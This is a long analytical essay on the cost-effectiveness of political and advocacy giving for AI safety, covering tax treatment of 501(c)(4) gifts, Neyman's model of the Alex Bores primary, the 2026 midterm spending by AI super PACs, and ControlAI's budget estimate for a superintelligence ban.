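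Public First Action, the advocacy group that received $20 million from Anthropic, used this arrangement in the 2026 midterms. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors had passed through the group to its super PACs. This is awkward for a group whose website lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Its largest disclosed individual donor, an AI policy researcher, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard." The rival super PAC Leading the Future named all its donors, although it also finances a 501(c)(4) that does not.

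### The restriction on Anthropic's gift

Most people first assumed that Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action would be spent on elections. Bloomberg Government reported it in February 2026 under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*. The AI news site Transformer later asked whether the gift complied with the ban on contributions by federal contractors, and Anthropic replied that it had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* noted that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned this restriction before, and that the misunderstanding had made the group look like a stronger opponent for Leading the Future.

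The restricted money could still affect elections indirectly. If a 501(c)(4) may spend just under half its budget on elections, then $20 million spent on public education allows nearly $20 million of other donors' money to go to election work. *What AI companies want*, a 2026 news report, reports that Public First Action said it had raised $80 million through June, so Anthropic had supplied a quarter of the total. In the second quarter, the group sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, which spent heavily on Bores.

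The line between education and electioneering is also unclear. One of the group's ads said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him in support of AI safeguards. Because the ad didn't tell people how to vote, it doesn't necessarily count as political activity under IRS rules. A ban on electoral use therefore reduces the effect a donor's gift can have on a campaign but doesn't eliminate it.

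### What the deduction is worth

The charitable deduction generally does not cover gifts to lobbying groups, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. Two new limits on the deduction took effect in 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025) explains that individuals can deduct only the part of their annual giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income. Kiplinger's *3 Major Changes to the 2026 Charitable Deduction* adds that for people in the top tax bracket, whose rate is 37%, each deducted dollar saves at most 35 cents.

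Take a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a research charity:

- The floor is 0.5% of $5 million, so she can't deduct the first $25,000.
- The other $975,000 saves her 35%, or $341,250 in federal tax.
- Her net cost is $658,750.

Giving $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) would leave her as well off as giving $1 million to the charity, so the 501(c)(4)'s work has to be 1,000,000 / 658,750 ≈ 1.52 times as good per dollar to break even. Under the old rules, with a full 37% deduction and no floor, the figure would have been 1.59, so tax reform has made lobbying slightly more attractive compared with research.

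Her other giving matters because the question is about her next gift. If she has already given $25,000 to another charity this year, she has met the floor, so the whole $1 million is deductible and the break-even figure rises to 1.54. A state income tax deduction could raise it further, for example to 1.82 if it saves her another $100,000.

For smaller donors, the tax advantage of giving to charity can disappear. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 a year can deduct nothing, because her floor is also $15,000. A dollar to a charity costs her the same as a dollar to a lobbying group, so the break-even figure is one. The same used to be true of everyone who takes the standard deduction, a flat amount for people who don't list their deductions individually. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a 2025 discussion, notes that this group includes some people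 with six-figure incomes.

From 2026, people who take the standard deduction can also deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts, or $2,000 for a married couple, according to Haynes Boone's *One Big Beautiful Bill Revamps Charitable Giving Tax Rules for 2026*. A single person with a 22% tax rate would save $220 on the first $1,000, which gives a break-even figure of 1.28. Gifts above that limit bring no deduction, so their break-even figure is one.

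### Gifts of stock

The comparison is different for the many potential donors at AI companies whose shares have risen enormously in value. If they sell the shares, they owe tax on the gain. Kaufman explains that donors who give the shares directly to a charity avoid this tax and can still deduct the full market value if they have held the shares for more than a year. Giving shares to a 501(c)(4) also avoids the tax but earns no deduction. The law taxes donors who give shares to a campaign as if they had sold the shares and given the proceeds.

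Suppose the donor with a $5 million income has shares worth $1 million that she bought for $200,000. If she sold them, she would owe 23.8% federal tax on the $800,000 gain, or $190,400, and keep $809,600. If she gives them to a charity, she loses that $809,600 but saves $341,250 through the deduction. Her real sacrifice is $468,350. Here is what the same sacrifice would provide elsewhere:

| Recipient | Tax on the gain | Deduction | Recipient gets | Break-even figure |
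|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | None | Yes | $1,000,000 | 1.00 |
| 501(c)(4), given shares | None | No | $578,000 | 1.73 |
| Campaigns and super PACs | Donor pays | No | $468,000 | 2.14 |

For a founder whose shares cost almost nothing, the last two figures rise to 1.81 and 2.38. A donor who wants to spend this money on elections also faces contribution limits. At $7,000 per candidate, she would need to give to 67 candidates to use up $468,000, so most of it would probably go to super PACs.

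The 501(c)(4) may also owe tax when it sells donated shares, with its gain measured from the donor's original purchase price. In any year when it spends money on elections, it owes tax on its net investment income or its election spending, whichever is smaller. Chung gives the rate as 21%, though a commenter on Kaufman's post thought it was usually 35%, which would make it better for the donor to sell the shares first. At 21%, a 501(c)(4) that sold $578,000 of these shares would keep at least $481,000, slightly more than it would get if the donor had paid 23.8% and given cash. For donors who pay 15% on gains, selling first would be better. Kaufman expects that most advocacy groups stick to lobbying and never face this tax, though it is worth asking before transferring shares.

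Annual ceilings also apply. Donors can generally deduct cash gifts to charities of up to 60% of their income, a limit that *Charitable Contribution Planning* (Mitchell, 2025) describes as now permanent. For gifts of shares, the limit is generally 30%, or $1.5 million in this example. That limit could easily affect someone who gives away most of a fortune at once.

### Money that can go only to charities

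A donor takes the tax deduction when she puts money into a donor-advised fund, so the deduction no longer affects where she should give that money. She can't take the money back to spend on politics, but she can choose between research charities and advocacy charities, with no tax penalty for choosing advocacy. If she also has savings outside the fund, she could give to charities from the fund and use those savings for lobbying or campaigns.

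Employer matching has a much larger effect than the deduction. With Anthropic's full three-to-one match, a $1 million cash gift would bring a charity $4 million at a net cost of $658,750. If the program excludes 501(c)(4)s, a lobbying group would have to do about 6.1 times as much good per dollar as the charity to be an equally good use of the donor's money. That figure assumes the company's money would otherwise do no good. If Anthropic would have given it to another worthwhile charity, the match adds only the difference in the good the two charities would do with it. Employees who expect a match should probably also consider advocacy charities before giving up on politics.

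### Should individuals leave research to foundations?

The usual answer to these tax disadvantages is for individuals to fund the political groups and leave the research to foundations. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* argues that big foundations can easily fill a charity's funding gap, but that the law restricts what they, unlike individuals, can give to 501(c)(4)s.

This argument is about the last factor in the formula for valuing a gift, the share that others would not have replaced. Suppose foundations would have covered half of a gift to a research charity and none of a gift to a lobbying group. The lobbying group, a 501(c)(4), then needs to be only 0.76 times as good per dollar as the charity, half of 1.52. In the cash example, the tax advantage disappears once foundations would have replaced about 34% of the charitable gift, which doesn't seem like much for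 a well-known research group with several large funders. But the foundation still has the money it saved. If it spends this on something nearly as good, the donor who leaves research to foundations gains much less than the calculation suggests.

Dickens replied that big funders' dislike of advocacy about extinction risk probably matters more than the law, because advocacy charities are short of money too. The author he was answering thought the shortage was still worst among 501(c)(4)s but gave no figures.

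Dickens seems right about this. Coefficient Giving's grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation shows that it can fund a 501(c)(4). Supporters of more political giving say that Coefficient Giving holds back mainly to protect its reputation, especially where a group attacks particular companies. It may also be concerned about its partisan image. According to Benjamin Todd of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, it had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks as of early 2025. The one big lobbying grant went to a bipartisan group.

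If foundations' preferences are the main obstacle, the advice to individuals changes, because a donor can support work that foundations avoid and still deduct the gift by funding an advocacy charity such as Palisade or PauseAI US. A 501(c)(4) then has to be 1.52 times as good as an advocacy charity, which is harder than being 1.52 times as good as a research group that foundations already like. It might still be the better choice if the charity has used up its lobbying allowance or if the donor wants to fund election work. Foundations' preferences can also change faster than the tax code, and Dickens was unsure whether advocacy charities would still be short of money a year later.

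### Public records and careers

Political donations can hurt a donor's chances of working in government. Anyone can search for donations to candidates, and some government employers do. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* distinguishes between about 4,000 political appointees, whom administrations have always screened for loyalty, and some 2.4 million civil servants, whom the government traditionally hired without regard to donations. The Trump administration has unusually emphasized loyalty in civil service hiring too, and may be using donations to judge it, although doing so is illegal.

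The evidence is mostly anecdotes and the judgment of about seven policy people the author consulted. In one story, someone lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier. The author had heard no such story about a civil service job, but estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20% harder to get one. Donations seem to matter little for technical jobs without a leadership role. Giving to both parties doesn't restore neutrality. Gifts to Republicans appear safer for now, but a future Democratic administration could hold them against an applicant.

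Neyman tried to work out when the harm to a donor's career outweighs the benefit of the gift. His calculation uses two numbers: *p*, the probability that the donor will want a federal job, and *r*, the value of having her in that job as a fraction of the value of having Bores in Congress. He measured everything in units of a 0.1% increase in Bores's chance of winning.

He estimated the benefit at about two units for someone who gives $7,000 to Bores and later supports similar candidates. To find the expected loss for a technical researcher, he assumed a 50% chance of an administration that discriminates against donors and a 20% chance that it would then reject her because of the gift. Since Bores's election is worth 1,000 units, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × *p* × 1,000*r*, or 100*pr* units. Giving is worthwhile if this is less than two, so *p* × *r* must be below 2%. For governance researchers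 he doubled the chance of rejection to 40%, which lowered the threshold to 1%.

For a typical technical researcher, Neyman put *p* at 5% to 10% and *r* at 1% to 3%. Multiplying even the highest values gives 0.3%, far below the threshold, so most technical researchers could give with a clear conscience. He thought it was a close call for governance researchers, and that a junior policy researcher in Washington with no history of donations should probably not give unless she would find it hard to work for the current administration anyway.

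Small political gifts are a poor choice because they do little good but still leave a permanent record. If *p* × *r* is between 0.1% and 0.2%, as Neyman thought typical for safety researchers, the thresholds imply that a gift must be at least $350 to $700 to be worth the risk. The person who reposted *Considerations around career costs of political donations* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested giving Democrats either nothing or more than $1,000. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* warns that people have ruled themselves out of AI policy jobs with gifts of less than $10. Donors who want to avoid a public record can give to a 501(c)(4) instead.

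In calculating his thresholds, Neyman assumed that the $7,000 would do roughly no good outside politics, because he considered political gifts so much better. If a gift to research would do half as much good as the gift to Bores, the net benefit of giving to politics falls from two units to one, and the thresholds fall to 1% and 0.5%. Most technical researchers would still be well below their threshold. Many governance researchers, for whom the decision was already close, would do better to give to research and keep their names off the political donation record.

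## What a dollar buys in an election

Neyman's advice on political gifts and government careers depends on how much good a gift to Alex Bores would do. He estimated this in October 2025 with a short model of Bores's primary. He concluded that raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point would take $85,000 on the day Bores announced his campaign, or $105,000 later in 2025. Twelve people giving the $7,000 maximum could nearly cover the first sum. Neyman's estimate can be checked more thoroughly than most in this debate, because he wrote down all his inputs, Dickens rebuilt the model a few weeks later, and Bores lost the primary in June 2026.

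### Neyman's model

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary wins the seat. Extra money changes the result only if Bores would otherwise have lost by fewer votes than the money brings in. The model therefore uses the chance of a narrow loss and the cost of gaining a vote, then applies two adjustments.

| Input | Value | Basis |
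|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bores loses by under 1,000 votes | 1.6% | Guessed vote shares, past turnout |
| Cost of one more vote | $300 | A $100 rule of thumb, tripled |
| Extra value of early money | 2 times, or 2.5 on launch day | Conversations with political operatives |
| Value lost to opposing spending | 10% | Guesses about a super PAC's response |

Neyman first estimated the chance of a narrow loss crudely, by assuming that the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points. The chance of a margin under one point is then 1 in 30. With three main candidates, Bores has a two-thirds chance of being one of the top two, and in a race that close he is as likely to lose as to win. The chance of a narrow loss is therefore 1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or about 1.1%.

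He then simulated the race with random vote shares, centered on 35% for Assemblymember Micah Lasher, 25% for Bores, 15% for city council member Erik Bottcher, and 25% for everyone else. This raised the estimated chance of losing by less than a point to 1.45%. He expected about 90,000 votes, so 1,000 votes equaled 1.1 points, and the estimated chance of losing by less than that was 1.6%.

At $300 each, 1,000 votes cost $300,000 and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, so each point costs about $190,000. Using 500 votes instead would give the same cost per point, because both the total cost and the chance of a loss that narrow would be half as large. This holds only for small sums, since in the model every extra vote costs the same and every small margin is equally likely.

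The estimate of $300 per vote had the weakest basis. Neyman's usual rule of thumb for a primary without much press attention was $100 per vote, based partly on figures experts mention casually. He tripled it because New York television is expensive and because he expected a well-funded race in one of the richest districts in the country. He warned readers not to trust the number very much, although people he trusted had found it reasonable.

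Early money is worth more because unions and politicians don't like to waste endorsements on candidates who can't win, and a strong first fundraising total can also keep rivals out. Operatives told Neyman that early dollars were worth two to four times as much as late ones. He used a factor of 2, the low end, because operatives have an interest in making donors hurry. For launch day he used 2.5, because campaigns put out a press release about their first-day total. Dividing $190,000 by these factors gives about $75,000 on launch day and $95,000 for other early money.

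The last adjustment was for Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by AI investors and executives. Neyman considered what would happen if Bores raised an extra $1 million on launch day:

- There was an 80% chance that the super PAC would join the race regardless. In that case it might spend $300,000 more in response.
- There was a 5% chance that it would join only because of the extra money. It might then spend $2 million.
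- He counted a super PAC dollar as a quarter as effective as an early gift, since it does nothing to win endorsements and the super PAC can't coordinate with a campaign.

The expected damage is $60,000 (0.8 × $300,000 / 4) plus $25,000 (0.05 × $2 million / 4), or 8.5% of the $1 million. Neyman rounded this up to 10%, which brought the two prices to $85,000 and $105,000.

The same discount applies to safety-minded donors who have reached the contribution limit. The donor with $100,000 could give Bores $7,000 directly, which buys about 0.08 points on launch day. If she gave the other $93,000 to a friendly super PAC that was a quarter as effective, each point would cost around $420,000, and she would buy about 0.22 points. More than 90% of her money would go through a channel that Neyman thought much less efficient, so his headline price doesn't apply to most of a large donor's money.

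### Dickens's check

Dickens rebuilt the model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain quantities. He thought Neyman's structure was very reasonable and kept it almost unchanged, but he used a range for most inputs where Neyman had used a single number. For the extra value of early money, for instance, he used a 50% interval of 1.33 to 3. (A 50% interval is one the author thinks has an even chance of containing the right answer.)

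Neyman's 50% interval for the cost of raising the chance of winning by one percentage point on launch day was $40,000 to $170,000. Dickens got $36,000 to $380,000. The low ends are close, but Dickens's high end is more than twice Neyman's, so Dickens found a greater risk that the campaign was a mediocre purchase but little more chance that it was a bargain.

Most of the extra width came from uncertainty about the cost of a vote. Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for research on it and found nothing to suggest that $100 for a typical race or $300 for New York was wrong. He still set the top of his interval at ten times the bottom. He thought another five to ten hours of work on this number would improve the model more than anything else. The next most important inputs were the multiplier for early money and the discount for opposing spending, both of which he called completely made up.

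He also thought the 10% discount for opposing spending was too low, though he had no evidence for a better figure. He didn't worry much about it because he mistakenly believed that super PACs can't advertise for or against particular candidates. They can, as long as they don't coordinate with a campaign, which makes it more likely that he was right about the discount.

### What political scientists know about the price of a vote

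The price of a vote is hard to learn from ordinary election results because candidates spend the most when they are in trouble. An incumbent who raises a fortune is often about to lose, which makes the money look useless. Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, dealt with this by studying US House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, moved the result by only about a third of a percentage point. In a race with 200,000 voters, that is about 660 votes at $150 each, or roughly $380 each in 2026 prices.

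Gerber (1998), in *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes Using Instrumental Variables*, used factors that influence spending but shouldn't directly affect votes, such as a challenger's personal wealth. He found larger effects than Levitt had, and about the same effect for incumbents as for challengers. *Votes or Money?* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2007), which Dickens also consulted, used the way interest groups divide their donations to estimate a price of $100 to $400 per vote, depending on the district.

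So $300 is well within the range of these numbers, but they all come from general elections, and field experiments suggest that primaries differ a great deal from those. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone, at the door or through advertising. Their best estimate of the persuasive effect in a general election was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet rarely changes that. If the effect really is zero, no amount of money buys a persuaded vote, though a campaign can still gain votes by getting its supporters to the polls.

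Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Bores ran in that kind of race, a Democratic primary in which most candidates had little national profile. This supports the choice to spend in primaries. It is weaker evidence of how much a dollar buys there, because the experiments tested ordinary amounts of contact, not contact with voters who had already seen twenty ads.

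They also found that the effects of persuading voters long before election day fade. This doesn't necessarily weaken the case for giving in October for a primary in June, because Neyman's early-money multiplier came from endorsements and weaker competition, which don't depend on voters remembering an ad. But nobody in this debate has tested that multiplier, which halves the estimated cost.

### Whether donors give too little to politics

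One argument for electoral giving is that politics looks strangely cheap. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) examines this puzzle, which the economist Gordon Tullock had raised thirty years earlier. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 national elections, while the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. If campaign money bought policy at anything like that ratio, companies should have been giving far more.

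"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" argues that campaign contributions mostly don't buy policy. Most of the money came from individuals, who gave more as they grew richer, as they might with other things they enjoy spending on. Only about one in four earlier studies found that contributions changed how legislators voted, and in the paper's own analysis the relationship nearly vanished after controlling for legislators' own leanings and constituents. If this is right, donors aren't missing a cheap way to influence policy.

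The finding applies less directly to Bores, because those studies measure whether a gift changes the votes of someone already in office. Neyman wanted to change who held the office, and he chose a candidate who had already fought for an AI safety law. A donor could accept the 2003 paper's findings on buying votes in Congress and still think that electing a different person matters.

Free riding is another possible explanation for why politics is cheap, and if it is right, altruistic donors would find bargains. A company that pays to elect a friendly candidate gets only a small part of the benefit, and its competitors get the rest for free, so every company gives too little. A donor who cares about the benefit to everybody doesn't have this problem. The argument is weakest where a few firms have an enormous amount at stake, because each of them then gets enough of the benefit to justify paying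 alone. Frontier AI regulation in 2026 was that kind of issue, and politics stopped being cheap in the race Neyman had picked.

### The Bores race

Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, got 11%, Nina Schwalbe 7% and George Conway 6%. If turnout was about 90,000, as Neyman expected, Bores lost by about 3,600 votes.

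Published totals for the outside spending differ mainly in which groups they include. The two big networks are Leading the Future and Public First, whose nonprofit received Anthropic's restricted $20 million. Sledge counts $21.3 million from those two for or against Bores. City & State gives about $8 million against him and $18 million for him, but the $18 million includes spending by a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the highest count, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting Lasher.

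Neyman correctly expected Leading the Future to get involved, but it spent $8 million, four times the $2 million he assumed for a full intervention. The $300,000 in his model covers only the additional spending that an extra $1 million for Bores might provoke from a super PAC already in the race, so it isn't comparable to the $8 million. If that response was also four times as large as he assumed, the discount rises from 8.5% to 34%, and raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point costs about $115,000 on launch day and $145,000 later in 2025. Dickens was probably right that 10% was too low, but correcting it raises the cost by little more than a third.

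The heavy spending casts much more doubt on the $300 price of a vote. Outside groups spent around $36 million on the two leading candidates. At $300 per vote, this would have moved 120,000 votes in a primary where Neyman expected 90,000 people to take part. Even at $600, roughly what his discount for super PACs implies, it would have moved 60,000. By the end, both sides must have been paying a great deal to reach voters who had already heard their messages.

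There had been some warning of this in 2022, when a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a crypto billionaire, spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon who worked on pandemic prevention. Flynn got about 18% of the primary vote, or roughly 13,000 votes. Even if the super PAC had won him every one of those votes, each would have cost it more than $750. Some effective altruists who gave to Flynn concluded that donors should look for candidates who have already won a local election, as Bores had.

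Giving to Bores on launch day may still have been a reasonable choice at the time. Early donors were trying to help him gain endorsements and credibility in an uncrowded race, and Neyman had said that a campaign's three-millionth dollar is worth less than its millionth. But his model assigned no value to later money from friendly super PACs, which came to around $18 million. If those allies would have spent heavily whatever Bores raised himself, their money would have won the easiest votes anyway, and each early gift mattered less. If his strong start helped persuade them to join, the early gifts may have mattered more than Neyman thought. It's hard to tell which happened.

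The two sides also spent nearly equal amounts, so the result is poor evidence that money doesn't work. Bores had $18 million to $19 million on his side, while Leading the Future and Bloomberg together spent $18 million to defeat him or elect Lasher. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the AI advocacy group Encode doubts that the industry's spending decided the race, citing the fact that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's loss. Calvin is hardly neutral, but there were other explanations for the result. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul both backed Lasher, which is why Neyman had made him the favorite.

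Safety-minded donors lost less than the result suggests. Rogelberg reports that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores. Bores would probably have given it more time and expertise, but the value of electing him was the difference between him and Lasher. The conversion to existential risk depends on Neyman's estimate of the seat's value, but in making that estimate Neyman described Bores's virtues in detail and said little about his rivals' positions on AI.

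### What one loss says about a 20% forecast

Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning, so the loss tells us very little about whether his forecast was right. A critic who gave Bores only a 2% chance would have expected a loss with 98% probability, compared with Neyman's 80%. Someone who had found the two equally credible should now favor the critic by 55 to 45. The loss is stronger evidence against the forecast of anyone who was confident that Bores would win. The prediction market Manifold gave him a 42% chance at one point during the campaign, and the loss counts slightly more against that estimate than against Neyman's.

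We would need results from about 70 similar contests to tell, with odds of 20 to 1, whether a forecaster who gives candidates a 20% chance of winning is accurate or whether those candidates really win 10% of the time. But Neyman expected opportunities this good to appear once every year or two.

The margin is slightly more informative. Neyman's central guess had Bores losing to Lasher by ten points, and he lost by four. That fits a model in which a close race was a real possibility, and it makes claims that Bores never had a chance hard to defend.

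Donors most need to know how much the next $85,000 would have changed Bores's chance of winning, and neither the result nor the margin shows that. If he had won by 3,600 votes, his donors would have felt vindicated, even though any one of them could have given nothing without changing the outcome. Measuring the effect of money requires many races, or experiments that vary the spending, so the political science research deserves more weight here than this one campaign.

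### Scott Wiener's race

Two days after his post on Bores, Neyman recommended Scott Wiener, a California state senator who was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. Wiener had written SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, a narrower transparency law that Newsom signed in 2025. Neyman thought a launch-day donation to Wiener was about 75% as good as one to Bores.

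The main uncertainty was whether Pelosi would retire, which she had not yet announced. Neyman put the chance that she would at 60%. He gave Wiener a 45% chance of winning if she retired and 10% if she ran again, which comes to 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 10% = 31%. Of the 75% figure, 58 percentage points came from helping Wiener win. Another 11 came from showing Wiener, a legislator who had fought the technology industry, that AI safety advocates would stand by him. The last 6 came from the chance that a strong fundraising total would nudge Pelosi into retiring.

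Pelosi announced her retirement within weeks, and Wiener won in November 2026. He beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Neyman's two forecasts implied about half a win on average, and the actual total was one.

This is good news for AI safety, but we can't give the donors much credit for it. Wiener had raised $1 million before he even announced, and he had support from housing and gay rights groups that cared nothing about AI risk. Neyman thought this strength made each extra dollar less useful. He was also less sure that Wiener would put AI safety first in Congress, and guessed that Wiener's top priority would be housing. Still, the result counts against treating the Bores race as proof that safety-minded donors can't pick winners.

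### The 2026 super PAC results

Both AI networks did well in the primaries. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost, and two had yet to face theirs. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. But the technology lobbyist Adam Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win.

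Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, shows how little win records mean. It claimed success in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) sorted the races by competitiveness in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

The headline from November was that the technology industry's money had failed. In White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, the side that crypto and AI super PACs backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by November 4. Those groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. But this combines two industries and, within AI, two camps that want opposite things. Separating the money in those twelve races gives a different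 impression:

| Source of money | On the winning side | On the losing side |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, for lighter AI regulation | None | South Carolina Senate, over $4 million; North Carolina 1st district, $0.5 million |
| Public First and Larsen's super PAC, for AI safeguards | Colorado 8th district, $1.6 million; Nebraska Senate, $0.3 million | Alabama 2nd district, $1 million |
| Guardrails Alliance, for stronger AI regulation | North Carolina 1st district, $0.6 million | None |
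| Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | None | Four Senate races, $2.1 million |
| Crypto groups | Nebraska Senate, $13.9 million | Six races, $69 million |

Crypto money accounts for about nine-tenths of the losses, and $64 million of it went into a single race, the failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. The AI industry could not have lost on that scale because it had spent so little on contested general elections. Sledge found in late October that they had received only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The bet in the title was on Darline Graham, a Republican whose Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

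In the table, the groups that want AI safeguards did better than the industry, but the numbers are tiny. Some of the entries are also misleading. Public First spent its $1 million in Alabama to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary. He won it, then lost in November to a Democrat whom crypto groups were trying to unseat. Leading the Future's money in North Carolina was also for a primary, which its candidate won before losing the general election.

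Party predicts the results better than anything about AI, since Democrats won eleven of the twelve races. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that they also took control of Congress that night. Most of the technology money in close races backed Republicans, and Stan notes that most Republicans with support from either AI camp lost in the closest contests. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it backed a winning Democrat in Colorado and a losing Republican in Alabama, which is what one would expect if its money had made no difference.

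### Whether money matters less once voters care

Some observers conclude from the industry's losses that money can buy influence over an obscure issue but not over one that voters care about. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers. Stan reports that on the night Graham lost, voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. If these observers are right, donors who care about AI safety have less to fear from industry money, and perhaps less need to spend their own.

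The election results are weak evidence for this, though it could be true. Crypto groups lost even more heavily on the same night, and probably few people in Ohio chose a senator because of digital assets. Voters may not have cared much about AI either. In a Blue Rose Research survey that Rogelberg cites, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. The ballot measures show that people will vote against a data center when asked about it directly, but a Senate race also involves the president, prices, abortion and other issues.

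The ads make the evidence harder to interpret. In the Illinois primaries in March, Fortune (2026) found that AI and crypto groups seldom mentioned their own industries and mostly promised to fight Donald Trump. A win for a candidate after such a campaign doesn't show that voters endorsed the industry's views on AI, and a loss can show that they rejected those views only if her opponent made an issue of where the money came from. Opponents did this in several races, and the $10 million Fairshake spent against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary failed to defeat her.

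A more mundane explanation, supported by Kalla and Broockman's experiments, is that advertising rarely persuades anyone in a general election, whether or not the issue is salient. We should therefore expect $64 million to achieve little in a Senate race where voters know both parties. Spending should achieve more in primaries, and crypto's did. White counts $48.5 million of crypto spending in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million, or 64%, backed winners. Some of that success surely came from picking candidates who would have won anyway, but the pattern fits the experiments better than it fits the idea that voters had turned against technology money in general.

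Testing the salience explanation would require comparing industry-backed candidates with similar candidates who lacked that support, in districts with the same partisan lean, to see whether the money helped less where voters cared more about AI. Until someone does this, a donor who likes electoral work should give more weight to the difference between primaries and general elections than to the industry's poor results on election night. That means giving early to a credible candidate in an open primary, ideally one where no billionaire is spending yet.

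## What a dollar buys in lobbying and public campaigns

Lobbying and public campaigns are meant to change what officeholders do, rather than who holds office, as electoral spending is. Few AI safety groups have published estimates of what a given budget for this work would achieve. The boldest estimate comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants an international ban on *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, April 2026) estimates the chance of a ban at about 10% if the group has $50 million a year and about 30% if it has $500 million a year.

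### ControlAI's price for a ban

On these numbers, the first ten percentage points cost $5 million each per year. Raising annual spending from $50 million to $500 million adds another 20 points at $22.5 million each. The authors call the $50 million figure very rough and give a range of $30 million to $80 million, or $3 million to $8 million for each of the first ten points.

The post refers only to the next few years, without giving a number. Among the obstacles, it lists having to raise the money again if a ban takes longer than one year. Over three years, the first ten points would cost $15 million each and the next twenty would cost $67.5 million each.

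The estimate is also of little use for judging what another dollar would do today. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, so its budget was presumably far below $50 million. Under the inverse rule of thumb for diminishing returns, each tenfold increase in the budget adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of a ban, here 20. Applied to smaller budgets, the rule puts that chance at zero at about $16 million a year. That result shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows that two guesses about huge budgets reveal little about a $100,000 gift to a small group. If ControlAI has to reach some minimum size before it can affect a treaty, early gifts help only if much larger ones follow.

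Miotti and colleagues say in a note that the probabilities are mostly gut feeling. They had considered six barriers:

- ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
- The low ends of its estimates, such as ad views per dollar, have to hold.
- The approach has to work at about $50 million a year, and donors have to keep paying if one year isn't enough.
- Extinction risk has to become a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other major countries.
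- The governments that champion a ban have to understand the risk well enough not to settle for ineffective measures.
- The major powers, including the United States and China, have to join and enforce the ban, or the countries that do join have to be strong enough to deter the rest.

A 10% chance of clearing all six barriers implies an average chance of 68% for each, given success on the ones before it. If each chance were 50%, the overall chance would be 1.6%. I expect the chance of clearing the last barrier to be much lower than 68%. The fourth looks hard too, since AI as a whole ranked only 29th of 39 issues in the survey of US voters mentioned earlier.

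Readers on LessWrong objected to the post's original headline, which gave a 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year. One called it clickbait because its only support was the note about gut feeling, and the post didn't explain why the larger budget would give a 30% chance rather than 3% or 0.3%. Another asked for a forecasting record, such as earlier annual reports whose predictions about costs and results had come true. Others thought these objections were unfair, since people on the site state probabilities from gut feeling all the time.

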